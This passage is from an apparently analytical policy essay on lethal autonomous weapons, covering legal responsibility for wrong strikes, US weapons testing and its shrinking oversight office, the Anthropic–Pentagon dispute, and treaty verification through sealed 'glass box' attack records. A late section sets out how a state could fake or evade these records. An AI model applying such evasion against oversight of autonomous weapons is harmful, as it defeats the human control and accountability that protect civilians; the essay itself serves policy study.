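If there is doubt, the law of war presumes that a person is a civilian, and it applies a similar presumption to objects civilians normally use. Sari argues that a weapon applies this rule in practice if it holds fire whenever its confidence score falls below a suitable threshold. That works only if the score falls when the evidence is weak, but a classifier can give a very high score to an unfamiliar object, such as the ice-cream van.

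A drone hunting launchers on land would probably work best if it asked a person when it had a link and broke off the attack when it did not. For a ship's gun facing a missile, people have to settle the conditions before they switch it on. The ICRC's approach fits that case well, because most of what the gun might hit is military by nature.

### Who answers for a wrong strike?

According to Sari, the June 2026 Geneva draft says that responsibility cannot pass to machines. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the same principle in an earlier draft, and added that responsibility is meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. But the principle does not establish what any particular person did wrong. In *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, Hughes (2020) says the difficulty is that the rules assume people do the fighting, while an autonomous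 weapon acts as both weapon and fighter.

A wrong strike does not prove that anyone broke the law. Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, points out that a rocket attack that destroys civilian housing is not always indiscriminate, let alone a war crime. In the case of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, the appeal judges asked whether an attacker could reasonably have believed that the object was contributing to military action. With an autonomous weapon, it is possible that nobody held a belief about the object it struck. A court would have to ask whether the user could reasonably have believed, before launch, that whatever the weapon selected would be a lawful target.

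Criminal liability usually requires more than an unreasonable belief. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects. Under its general rule, people intend a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have interpreted that knowledge as virtual certainty, so taking a bad risk is not enough.

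The judges who tried the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda described directing an attack as "selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack". A defence lawyer could argue that the operator of an autonomous weapon only decided on the attack, because the machine selected the target.

This argument fails if the operator chose a civilian category. Ukrainian officials say that the Zaporizhzhia drone had software trained to find propane tanks and that Russian operators sent it to a petrol station. If so, and if the operators knew that the station was civilian, they directed an attack at a civilian object. It would not matter which tank the camera picked or that the drone hit a wall first, since the crime lies in directing the attack.

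An operator who chooses a lawful category but uses the weapon recklessly is a harder case. Suppose the operator sets four drones to the lower threshold and sends them into the busy area with 600 lorries, where only 29% of accepted objects are launchers. If the drones' errors are independent, the chance that at least one attacks a lorry is 1 − 0.29⁴, or more than 99%. A prosecutor could argue that an operator who had those figures knew the drones would attack a lorry.

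With a single drone, the chance of a wrong choice would be 71%, which is high but well short of virtual certainty. The ICRC would call either attack indiscriminate. Additional Protocol I lists its own serious crimes, called grave breaches. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia read the Protocol's word "wilfully" as including recklessness, and a court using that standard could convict more easily. But simple carelessness, such as never asking for the error rate, would probably not be enough under either treaty.

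Knowing that some mistake is nearly certain cannot by itself amount to criminal intent. If 96% of a drone's choices are correct and an army launches 100 such drones, there is a 98% chance that at least one chooses wrongly, again assuming independent errors. The same calculation applies to 100 human crews with the same accuracy. An army that sends out those crews knows that somebody will probably make a mistake, but it does not intend to attack civilians.

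Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is also responsible for crimes committed by his forces if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent, but the rule applies only if someone under the commander committed a crime. A machine cannot commit a crime, so if the operator lacked the necessary intent, even a careless commander is not liable under this rule.

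State responsibility does not depend on anyone's intent. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. A state cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software, because its own personnel launched the weapon. But a claimant still has to show a violation, and the duty to verify requires only what is feasible. If the armed force tested the weapon properly, chose a cautious threshold and kept the search area small, there may be no violation even though the weapon destroyed a baker's van.

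States disagree about whether existing law leaves gaps in accountability. In a Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March 2026, the chair of the Geneva group said that some states want new rules to close these supposed gaps. Russia and the United States were among those arguing that existing law is enough.

An accountability gap remains when an operator chooses a lawful category of target but leaves the weapon to select the victim, though the gap is narrower than the phrase "killer robots" suggests. It covers users who were careless but did not intend harm, and deaths that nobody could feasibly have prevented. Ordinary weapons also cause such deaths, but autonomy widens the gap because there may be no person whose belief about the victim a court can examine.

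States could narrow it by making the careless launch of an autonomous weapon an offence under military law. They could also agree to compensate victims of wrong strikes without requiring proof of a violation. Compensation would probably be more dependable for the baker's family, who would need to show only that the weapon hit the van and that the van was not a lawful target.

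## Who tests the weapon before it is used?

An officer can know how often an autonomous weapon picks the wrong target only if someone has measured it. In the United States, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), assigns that work to the developer's engineers, operational testers, military lawyers and a few senior officials.

### From the developer to the final approval

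The company that builds the weapon and the armed service that buys it test it first. They have the best access to evidence, including the code, the training images and the failed runs. The Pentagon's research office oversees these trials and the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The directive sets no maximum failure rate and requires only "sufficient confidence". Outsiders usually learn only what the company chooses to advertise, such as the number of images a missile's software trained on.

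In operational testing, troops use the weapon in conditions meant to resemble combat, against opponents who try to defeat it. The armed services run these trials. For major programmes and others on its oversight list, a separate Pentagon office under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the test plans and judges the results. This office doesn't build or buy weapons, so it has less reason to want them to pass. Its annual report, which federal law requires, gives outsiders their best view of American weapons testing. Even so, an armed force has good reason to keep a seeker's error rates secret, because an enemy could exploit them.

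Lawyers carry out the weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the Protocol but requires such reviews as a matter of policy. The lawyers depend heavily on the testers. If no trial put a civilian lorry in front of the weapon, the lawyers have little basis for deciding whether it can distinguish lorries from launchers.

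Britain has joined the Protocol, so Article 36 binds it. Military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre review its weapons at several points during procurement. The ministry keeps individual reviews confidential, and the treaty doesn't oblige any state to publish them. Outsiders in either country therefore can't check whether the lawyers saw an error rate for civilian vehicles before approving a weapon.

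The last American check is approval by senior officials. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development. It needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research. By then the officials should have the test results and a completed legal review. They must verify, among other things, that trained operators can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force and that someone will watch for changes that could make the weapon fail.

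The word "appropriate" can be interpreted broadly. The Congressional Research Service describes the review process in its *Defense Primer* and explains elsewhere that human judgement over the use of force does not require a human in the loop. A commander can exercise that judgement by assessing the area and deciding to launch. The directive therefore permits fully autonomous weapons if they pass the checks.

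Many autonomous weapons don't need the senior officials' approval. The directive exempts human-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles from very fast or massed attacks, if they target equipment such as missiles or drones. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive senior review for urgent military need. In both cases, the military must still test the weapon and review its legality.

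Human Rights Watch noted that in 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) infers from the policy that the United States does not currently authorise offensive fully autonomous weapons, but adds that the Pentagon has not directly denied deploying them.

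Congress can see more than the public. The Pentagon must report to the congressional defence committees every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 also requires the Pentagon to notify the committees of any waiver within 30 days and give the reason and expected duration, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, which catalogues AI legislation. The details may be in a classified annex.

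### What a clean test record proves

Suppose testers put a civilian lorry in front of a weapon 300 times, and it never attacks. That doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the real rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, at 95% confidence, any rate so high that a clean record would happen less than 5% of the time. The limit is where

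(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean trials support a claim of "below 1%", and 3,000 support "below 0.1%".

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Wrong attacks per 10,000 lorries at that limit | Chance of a clean record if the real rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 | 97% |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 100 | 74% |
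| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10 | 5% |

The last column shows why proof is difficult. A weapon that fails once in 1,000 encounters has a 74% chance of getting through the 300 trials needed to support "below 1%" without a failure. To have about a three-in-four chance of proving a claim this way, developers therefore need a weapon that fails about a tenth as often as the claim allows. If the weapon fails once, they can still support "below 1%", but they need about 475 trials instead of 300.

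The calculation assumes that testers draw their trials from the conditions the weapon will meet in use, which matters as much as the number of trials. They would learn nothing about how the weapon responds to lorries from 300 flights over an empty desert, and very little from 300 passes over the same parked lorry on one sunny afternoon.

Suppose the weapon has to work in three kinds of surroundings, three kinds of weather and from four viewing angles. That makes 36 combinations, so 300 trials spread evenly give about eight for each. Eight trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate for that combination is below 31%. Testers could pool all 300 trials if the failure rate were much the same everywhere, but recognition software can be excellent in familiar surroundings and poor in new ones. If they pool the trials anyway, the weapon may fail very often in a foggy town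 with little effect on the overall failure rate.

An enemy also chooses conditions deliberately. One who discovers that the weapon mistakes ambulances for launchers when approaching them from behind will try to create that situation. The directive therefore calls for tests against "adaptive adversaries". Such tests help find weaknesses, but no number of successful trials can rule out a trick that nobody has thought of.

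The directive's written rules account for the limits of testing. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings change so much that the approval no longer covers them. Commanders must also use weapons in ways consistent with their testing, so they can't rely on a launcher-hunting drone's desert record when using it in a city.

### Why retraining restarts the count

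Retraining a recognition model changes the numbers it uses to turn an image into a score. After engineers add pictures of camouflaged launchers, the model may recognise them, but the same changes can make it misclassify a van that it used to classify correctly. The 300 clean trials tested the old model, so they don't support the 1% limit for the new one, though they may be a good reason to expect it to behave similarly.

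American policy requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon on new data, which is sensible when an enemy keeps changing camouflage. It also requires further changes to be tested to ensure they haven't degraded critical safety features. These requirements can conflict. If each version needs 300 realistic trials and a range can run ten a day, testing takes a month. A developer who retrains the model every two weeks would never finish testing one version before replacing it.

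Simulation is the obvious solution, and the directive encourages it. Testers can run every new model through thousands of recorded scenes overnight, which is a good way to catch a model that has become worse at something the recordings contain. But if developers keep adjusting the model until it passes, the scenes become a kind of training data, so testers need to keep some of them secret. Tests in simulated fog predict performance in real fog only if the two affect the software similarly.

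The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can order additional trials when a weapon's behaviour changes after the initial operational tests. The amount of retesting therefore depends partly on this office, which has become much smaller.

### A smaller test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop functions that the law didn't require and to cut its civilian staff. He argued that the office was slowing the delivery of the best weapons to troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*.

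The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and programmes on the oversight list from 265 to 173, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) that cites the review. The number of programmes per civilian post therefore rose from about two to nearly six. This ratio is crude, because the posts include administrative staff and leave out military personnel, but the direction is clear enough. Staff told GAO they had been given more programmes, including some in areas where they lacked expertise.

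Coverage is particularly thin for weapons on a fast-track route that skips some of the usual acquisition steps. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Two years earlier, the office had received $10.6 million to expand this work.

Robert Behler, who led the office during the first Trump administration, doubted that about 30 people could do everything the law requires of it. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", as reported in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

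These figures cover all weapons, and they measure the office's capacity rather than the faults it has missed. The services still have to test autonomous weapons whether or not the office oversees the tests. But with less oversight, someone outside the programme is less likely to notice that a trial was too easy. For a weapon that selects targets, a trial could be too easy because the test range contained no civilian traffic.

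### Counter-drone weapons and a new command

The pressure for speed is strongest for weapons that shoot down drones. On 5 November 2026 Hegseth issued a corrected version of a September memo on approving them. According to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force in charge of the effort. The correction also rerouted legal reviews, which now go to the Pentagon's General Counsel through the task force's own legal adviser.

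Parts of this policy could speed up approval without weakening it. The task force will maintain shared technical data and hazard assessments for safety reviews (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). For example, if the army has already established how far a gun's fragments travel, the navy does not need to repeat the work.

The rule on delays is more worrying because of the incentive it creates. An official who asks for another month of trials has to report a risk, but the rule doesn't require a matching report from one who approves a weapon too early. An office that counts only the harm from delay will tend to approve too much, though counting that harm is reasonable, since drones can kill people while the paperwork circulates.

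Not every counter-drone weapon is autonomous, and some only jam radio signals. Many of the autonomous ones would avoid senior review, because the directive exempts supervised guns that defend a base against a sudden drone attack. That leaves testing and legal review as the main checks before such a gun enters service, and the memo tells officials to hurry both.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would put the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026, and the team building it aims for an initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Such a command needs legislation, though the team's memo suggests that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act in time.

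The command's effect on testing will depend on its powers. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities". Under the present directive, the services develop and test their own weapons and submit them for senior review. If the command does the same, people ordered to field drones quickly would also run many of the trials. That is already true of the services to some extent, which is why an independent test office exists.

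### The Senate panel's rules

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would write much of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main provisions. Systems would have to let operators supervise and stop them, and record the data and logic behind each target selection. The Pentagon would have to maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, so it regulates these weapons without trying to prevent them.

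Writing the review into law would make it harder for a defense secretary to abolish. The repository might be even more useful, because near misses are much more common than disasters and can reveal a fault before it kills anyone. But the draft relies on the same test office that has lost most of its civilian posts to ensure that these weapons work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

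These rules had not become law by 8 December 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the bill. Congress still had to pass it. The research and testing title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on the test office's deputy directors, a test repository and an alternative testing route for selected programmes, but no heading that refers to general rules for autonomous weapons. The rules could appear in another part of the bill, so the negotiators may not have dropped them. The House's earlier, less detailed version would have required the Pentagon to update its directive instead.

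The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, had already given the Pentagon 90 days to revise Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. The memorandum also called for standard methods of testing military AI within 120 days. These could matter more than the directive's wording if they specify which conditions a test must cover.

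Under a separate bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin, the Pentagon could use certain waivers only with evidence that an AI system makes no more errors than people do, according to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). This test is attractive but hard to apply, because armed forces seldom record how often people choose the wrong target.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A company that supplies the software can also try to limit its use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*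 (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the best current AI models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people, and that the necessary safeguards did not exist. He did not object to such weapons in principle, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. The Pentagon answered that it did not want to use AI in weapons that operate without human involvement. But it insisted on access to the models for all lawful purposes and said a company should not dictate military decisions.

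In public, the two sides disagreed more about who would decide when Claude was ready to choose targets than about whether it was ready. Amodei's view on reliability is plausible, given how badly recognition software can perform in unfamiliar places, but a general statement about AI models doesn't establish the failure rate of a particular weapon. The Pentagon's assurance about its intentions wasn't evidence of reliability either. Both sides could have made a better case with trial results.

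The Pentagon's best argument on authority is that voters can remove a government but not a company's management. A commander also can't base plans on a system that its supplier might withdraw in the middle of a war. According to Human Rights Watch, American forces reportedly used Claude with the Maven targeting system in the campaign against Iran, which began the day after Trump's order. Claude's role was decision support, but the case shows how quickly an armed force can come to depend on one supplier.

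The case for Anthropic is that a manufacturer usually knows its product's weaknesses better than the buyer does, and may reasonably decline to sell it for a use it considers unsafe. Limiting use to "all lawful purposes" also does little to guarantee reliability, because the law requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target but sets no maximum error rate for a weapon.

Refusing to supply software for a purpose is different from being able to switch it off later. NSPM-11 addresses the ability to switch it off, requiring that no company be able to disable military AI, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule is also good for testing, because old test results would be nearly worthless if a supplier quietly replaced the model.

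The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though it allows waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reads this as covering companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is less direct, but after the Anthropic dispute a supplier would be unwise to assume a narrower meaning.

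If the government alone decides, its own tests have to provide the safeguard that a supplier's refusal might have provided. NSPM-11 partly addresses this by requiring rigorous testing and calling for AI that is reliable and controllable. But it is hard to see how the Pentagon will meet that standard while cutting its independent testers.

### Is adoption outpacing testing?

Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it, and that the battlefield has become the testing ground. Simulations and trials give only a partial picture of how these systems fail, and the systems' opacity makes the causes of failure hard to find. Human Rights Watch considers withdrawing a faulty system later an inadequate safeguard, because people will already have been used as test subjects.

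The briefing that makes this argument covers decision-support systems and explicitly excludes autonomous weapons. Its reasoning applies at least as strongly to them, since no analyst reviews the output before the strike. The American figures on fast-track programmes are also consistent with the claim, but they concern oversight of weapons in general and don't show how well the services tested any particular one.

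The military argues for speed because people are also harmed while a defence awaits approval. Drone designs change quickly, so a defence that takes two years to approve may arrive after the enemy has switched to something else. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

Suppose drones destroy two parked aircraft a month at a base, and a new gun would stop them. Testing the gun for three more months would mean losing six aircraft. That delay will look foolish afterwards if the trials only confirm that the gun works, but worthwhile if they reveal that it also fires on air ambulances. Nobody knows the result beforehand, so the decision should depend on what the gun might hit by mistake and how much earlier trials have already ruled out.

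The argument for speed is therefore much stronger for a gun at a remote base with closed airspace than for a drone that hunts vehicles on public roads. An armed force could use the gun at the remote base first, while testers try it against light aircraft and helicopters, and move it closer to a city only if it passes. GAO has recommended something similar for weapons generally, with testers involved from the start and repeated rounds of testing. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's thirteen recommendations and partly agreed with five. For software that changes often, the same approach would mean keeping the last tested model on the weapon until its replacement has passed testing.

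## Who can check the choice after the strike, and could states check one another?

Suppose a drone sent to hunt rocket launchers destroys a baker's van. The target profile may have been too loose, or an officer may have set the confidence threshold too low. The software may have given the van a very high score, or it may have found a real launcher and then followed the van by mistake when the two passed each other. The crater would look the same in each case, but each mistake has a different remedy, and different people may have to answer for it.

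Conn (2025) points out that the links between a weapon's components make the cause of an error hard to determine. An investigator who knows only that the weapon attacked can't tell where the error began.

### What an investigator would need

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Sensor images or signals, from first detection to impact | What the weapon could detect, including people nearby |
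| Software version and target profile | Whether testers had approved this version, and what people had told it to attack |
| Confidence threshold and match score | How doubtful the match was, and whether the weapon applied its settings correctly |
| Tracking log | Whether the weapon hit the object it had selected |
| Operators' actions and the state of the radio link | Who set the limits, and whether anyone could have stopped the attack |
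| Images of the site afterwards | What the weapon hit |

With the original images and an exact copy of the software, an investigator could rerun the attack on a computer. If the van scored 0.82 against a threshold of 0.8, a slightly stricter setting would have prevented the attack. If it scored 0.95, the developers probably need to retrain the software. The investigator couldn't use a newer version for this test, because retraining changes the scores.

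A weapon that explodes on its target usually destroys its memory. Any surviving parts land on the other side's territory, so the force that launched the weapon may never recover them. That force can encrypt the memory to keep an enemy from reading it, but then outside investigators can't read it either. The Zaporizhzhia wreckage was unusual because its module was unencrypted, but even there officials described no flight log.

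The weapon could transmit its records before impact. A summary with one 50-kilobyte image and a kilobyte of scores and settings would take about four seconds over a weak link carrying 100 kilobits a second. Full video of a nine-hour mission, at 5 megabits a second, would total about 20 gigabytes and take nearly 19 days over the same link. Only the summary is realistic unless the link is much better, and even that is lost if jamming cuts the link on the final approach.

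Records made before launch are much easier to keep. The armed force can store a copy of the software, the target profile, the threshold and the permitted search area at its base, whatever happens to the weapon. These would show whether people had given the weapon reasonable instructions, but not how it classified the van.

In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian think tank CIGI, calls for armed forces to document decisions throughout a system's life. The proposal covers operators, commanders and legal advisers, and the records would have to support independent review as well as internal record-keeping. The American Senate panel's draft rules concentrate on recording the data and logic behind each target selection. Marijan's broader version seems better for weapons that destroy themselves, because it would preserve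 a record of the decisions people made beforehand. It still depends on the armed force letting an independent reviewer see the files.

### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a deadly drone attack on an American base in Jordan. One strike in Iraq hit a parked car, and the explosion killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who, according to his family, was standing a few metres away.

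Later that month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said Project Maven's software had helped identify the targets. The military eventually accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. In January 2025 it sent his family a letter of condolence that did not explain how he had died.

Two years after the strike, journalists asked whether AI had caused the error. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), from a joint investigation with The Independent, reports that a military spokesperson first said an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

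Airwars says the answers appear to contradict each other. Both can be true, but then the first means very little, because investigators won't find an indication of AI if nobody recorded its use. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and says none so far has examined the technology used to choose the target.

Marijan calls al-Rawi the first publicly known victim of an airstrike with officially acknowledged AI-assisted targeting, which goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Officials have acknowledged his death and the use of AI for that night's strikes as a group, but they have not confirmed that AI helped choose this particular car.

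Other basic facts were hard to settle. In an earlier Airwars record of the incident, most sources said al-Rawi and another named man belonged to no militant group, while one listed both among a brigade's "martyrs". An American report in December 2024 admitted two civilian deaths but did not specify whether they happened in Iraq or Syria.

His death also doesn't show that anyone misidentified the car. If the car was a lawful target, an investigator would need to know whether the crew could see a person beside it and how they weighed the danger to him. The AI's output would provide only part of this information.

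The American agency responsible for much of Maven has since created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI, according to Airwars. If the label stayed attached when analysts copied the information into a target file, a later investigator could at least find out whether AI had contributed. Someone investigating a strike by an autonomous weapon would already know that a machine chose the target, but the evidence of how it did so might be lost.

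### Britain and the uncounted mistakes

Detailed records are of limited use if the armed force doesn't know which strikes went wrong. In *Autonomous military targeting*, published by the British group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm while it plans for autonomous targeting.

Even if every weapon keeps a perfect log, a force that doesn't find out about its mistaken strikes will underestimate its error rate. Suppose it carries out 1,000 autonomous attacks and hits the wrong object in 50. If it learns of only 5, it will calculate an error rate of 0.5% instead of 5%. Commanders may then send the weapon into busier places, and engineers won't know which images to add to its training data.

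A weapon's log can't show by itself that the target was misidentified, because if the weapon classifies a van as a launcher, the log records a successful attack on a launcher. Somebody has to compare the log with other evidence, such as images of the site, hospital records or reports from relatives. A force that relies only on its own sensors to find mistakes will tend to miss the ones those sensors caused.

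### Why other states can't simply inspect the weapon

A state may be willing to investigate its own strikes but have no way to check what its rivals do. Arms treaties often limit things that inspectors can see. For example, under a former treaty on conventional forces in Europe, states exchanged photographs of their tanks and details of the tanks' weight and main gun calibre.

A ban on all armed drones would be fairly easy to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays and attachment points under the wings. But Altmann (2024) writes in *Verification Is Possible* that around 40 countries already own armed drones and will not give them up soon. A ban that covers only autonomous attacks would be much harder to check, because two drones can look identical when one needs human approval to fire and the other doesn't. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous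 Weapons Convention* that changing from one to the other might be as simple as flipping a switch in the software.

Inspectors could in principle read the code, but armed forces would almost certainly refuse to allow it. Turkey said in Geneva in September that nothing in the expert group's report should require states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. Reading the code would not achieve much anyway because, as Altmann points out, the owner could load a different version soon after the inspectors left.

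Inspectors may not know which equipment to inspect. The expert group's adopted definition covers weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. Sari explains in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this change matters for networks, where one sensor might find a target, a computer elsewhere might confirm it and a third device might attack it. Different equipment might fill each role the next time, so it may be impossible to say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon.

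Some treaties work without inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, though neither includes compliance measures. Independent organisations monitor the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. But autonomy could give an army a large advantage in speed, so a state that obeyed a ban would have more reason to worry about a rival that didn't. An American government commission on AI concluded that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable", but recommended looking for ways to verify it.

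### Sealing the record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars that campaigns for limits on military robots. They propose checking human control after an attack instead of inspecting software before it. Their treaty would ban autonomous weapons, except for some defences against incoming projectiles, and require a person to select each target. They also propose a system for proving that a person did so.

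1. The operator's console records the video and data on the screen, the commands and a view of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander, who might each hold a physical key needed to use the weapon.
2. The state keeps the part of this record that runs from just before the selection of the target to the order to attack.
3. A tamper-proof device at the console stores the time of the order and a hash of the record. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The proposal calls the device a "glass box" because its design is public.
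4. A second glass box on the weapon detects when it fires, and stores the time and a hash of the weapon's own data. The console also sends its hash and time to this box, as evidence that the two were in contact.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check that the boxes work and copy the hashes and times.
6. If someone later questions an attack, the organisation asks the state for the original record, calculates the hash again and compares it with the stored one.

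Changing even one bit of the record produces a different hash. A common type of hash has 256 bits, so there are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes. A forger would have to try roughly that many videos to replace an embarrassing one with another that had the same hash. Nobody can reconstruct the video from the hash, so the treaty organisation can hold proof of what the state recorded without seeing any of it.

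The times provide another check. If the weapon fired at 14:03:07 and the console sent the order at 14:03:09, the order can't have caused the attack.

Altmann developed the idea further in 2024, suggesting that states could put the hashes on a national server for the organisation to download. The organisation would wait months, though probably not much more than a year, before requesting the original records, so that they would no longer help an enemy. It could investigate attacks chosen at random or ones that seemed suspicious.

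Suppose a state registers 10,000 attacks in a year, and 100 of them have missing or visibly false records. If the organisation checks 300 attacks at random, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100. If only 10 attacks have such records, the chance falls to 26%, so random checks detect routine cheating much more reliably than rare violations.

Suspicious events might include a reaction too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more groups than its operators could control. For example, if 200 drones attacked 200 separate vehicles within a minute and the base had ten operators, each operator would have had three seconds per target.

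### How a state could cheat

A matching hash proves that nobody changed the record after the glass box sealed it, but the record may have been false from the start. A state could film an officer pressing a button while software made the choice, or feed invented commands into the console. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave a command, and claim only that the evidence can be made hard to forge. A state might easily fake the record of one attack, but faking thousands, with screen images that agree with the weapon's own data, would take considerable effort.

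Even an authentic record may show very little human judgement. If an officer approved a target every two seconds, the records would still have valid hashes. The video would at least show how long the officer looked and at what, which a government's assurance that there was a "human in the loop" would not.

Inspectors check attacks rather than code, so changing the software in wartime doesn't directly defeat the scheme. A greater danger is an attack that is never registered. If a state uses an unregistered drone or removes its glass box, the attack leaves no hash to compare and won't appear in any random sample of registered attacks. Investigators would have to find it through wreckage, witnesses or intelligence, and the state could claim that the drone belonged to someone else.

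In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann expect national intelligence to reveal any forbidden activity large enough to pose a significant strategic threat. This expectation was more convincing when such weapons seemed likely to need large, conspicuous test programmes. Developers could test software on cheap commercial modules like the one found at Zaporizhzhia, and the tests would look the same from a satellite as work on piloted drones.

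One-way drones are particularly difficult to check because a glass box on the weapon would explode with it. Altmann suggests that such a drone should send its data to the control station before the attack, where a computer would calculate both hashes. But then one owner would hold all the evidence in one place, with no independent record aboard the weapon. Jamming could also make an honest state look guilty. If a pilot marks a target and the drone loses contact before sending its data, the files will lack the proof of human control.

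A thief who stole the hashes would learn nothing useful from them, as Altmann says, but the times stored with them would reveal how often each console ordered attacks and how the tempo changed. The original videos would be even more sensitive, since they show what a force's sensors can detect and how its operators work. Waiting a year protects a particular operation, but the videos could still reveal the abilities of sensors that may be in use for a decade.

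Altmann expects the extra equipment to cost very little compared with the weapons. This is plausible for a large drone that flies hundreds of missions but doubtful for cheap drones that fly once, especially if the treaty organisation has to register every drone and inspect its box.

He acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically, and proposes simulations followed by trials with real hardware. Countries have run similar joint exercises for nuclear disarmament. States could start a voluntary version without a treaty. A trusted intermediary would hold the hashes, and a state accused of an autonomous attack could release its record and ask the intermediary to confirm that nobody had altered it. That would help an honest state defend itself, but it would not expose a state that stayed silent.

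Altmann also argues that a ban would require armed forces to give up little, because weapons that search an area for targets do not yet exist, apart from possible early models in Libya and Ukraine. But Harpy is already such a weapon, and its owners would have to give it up under the ban he describes.

The ICRC would allow some weapons of that kind within strict limits, so inspectors would need to know what limits people had set. They would learn nothing by asking whether a person chose each target. States could use the same method to seal the target profile, threshold, search area and time limit before launch. If the weapon later hit a baker's van, the state could not claim to have used stricter settings than it did.

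### What the experts agreed in September

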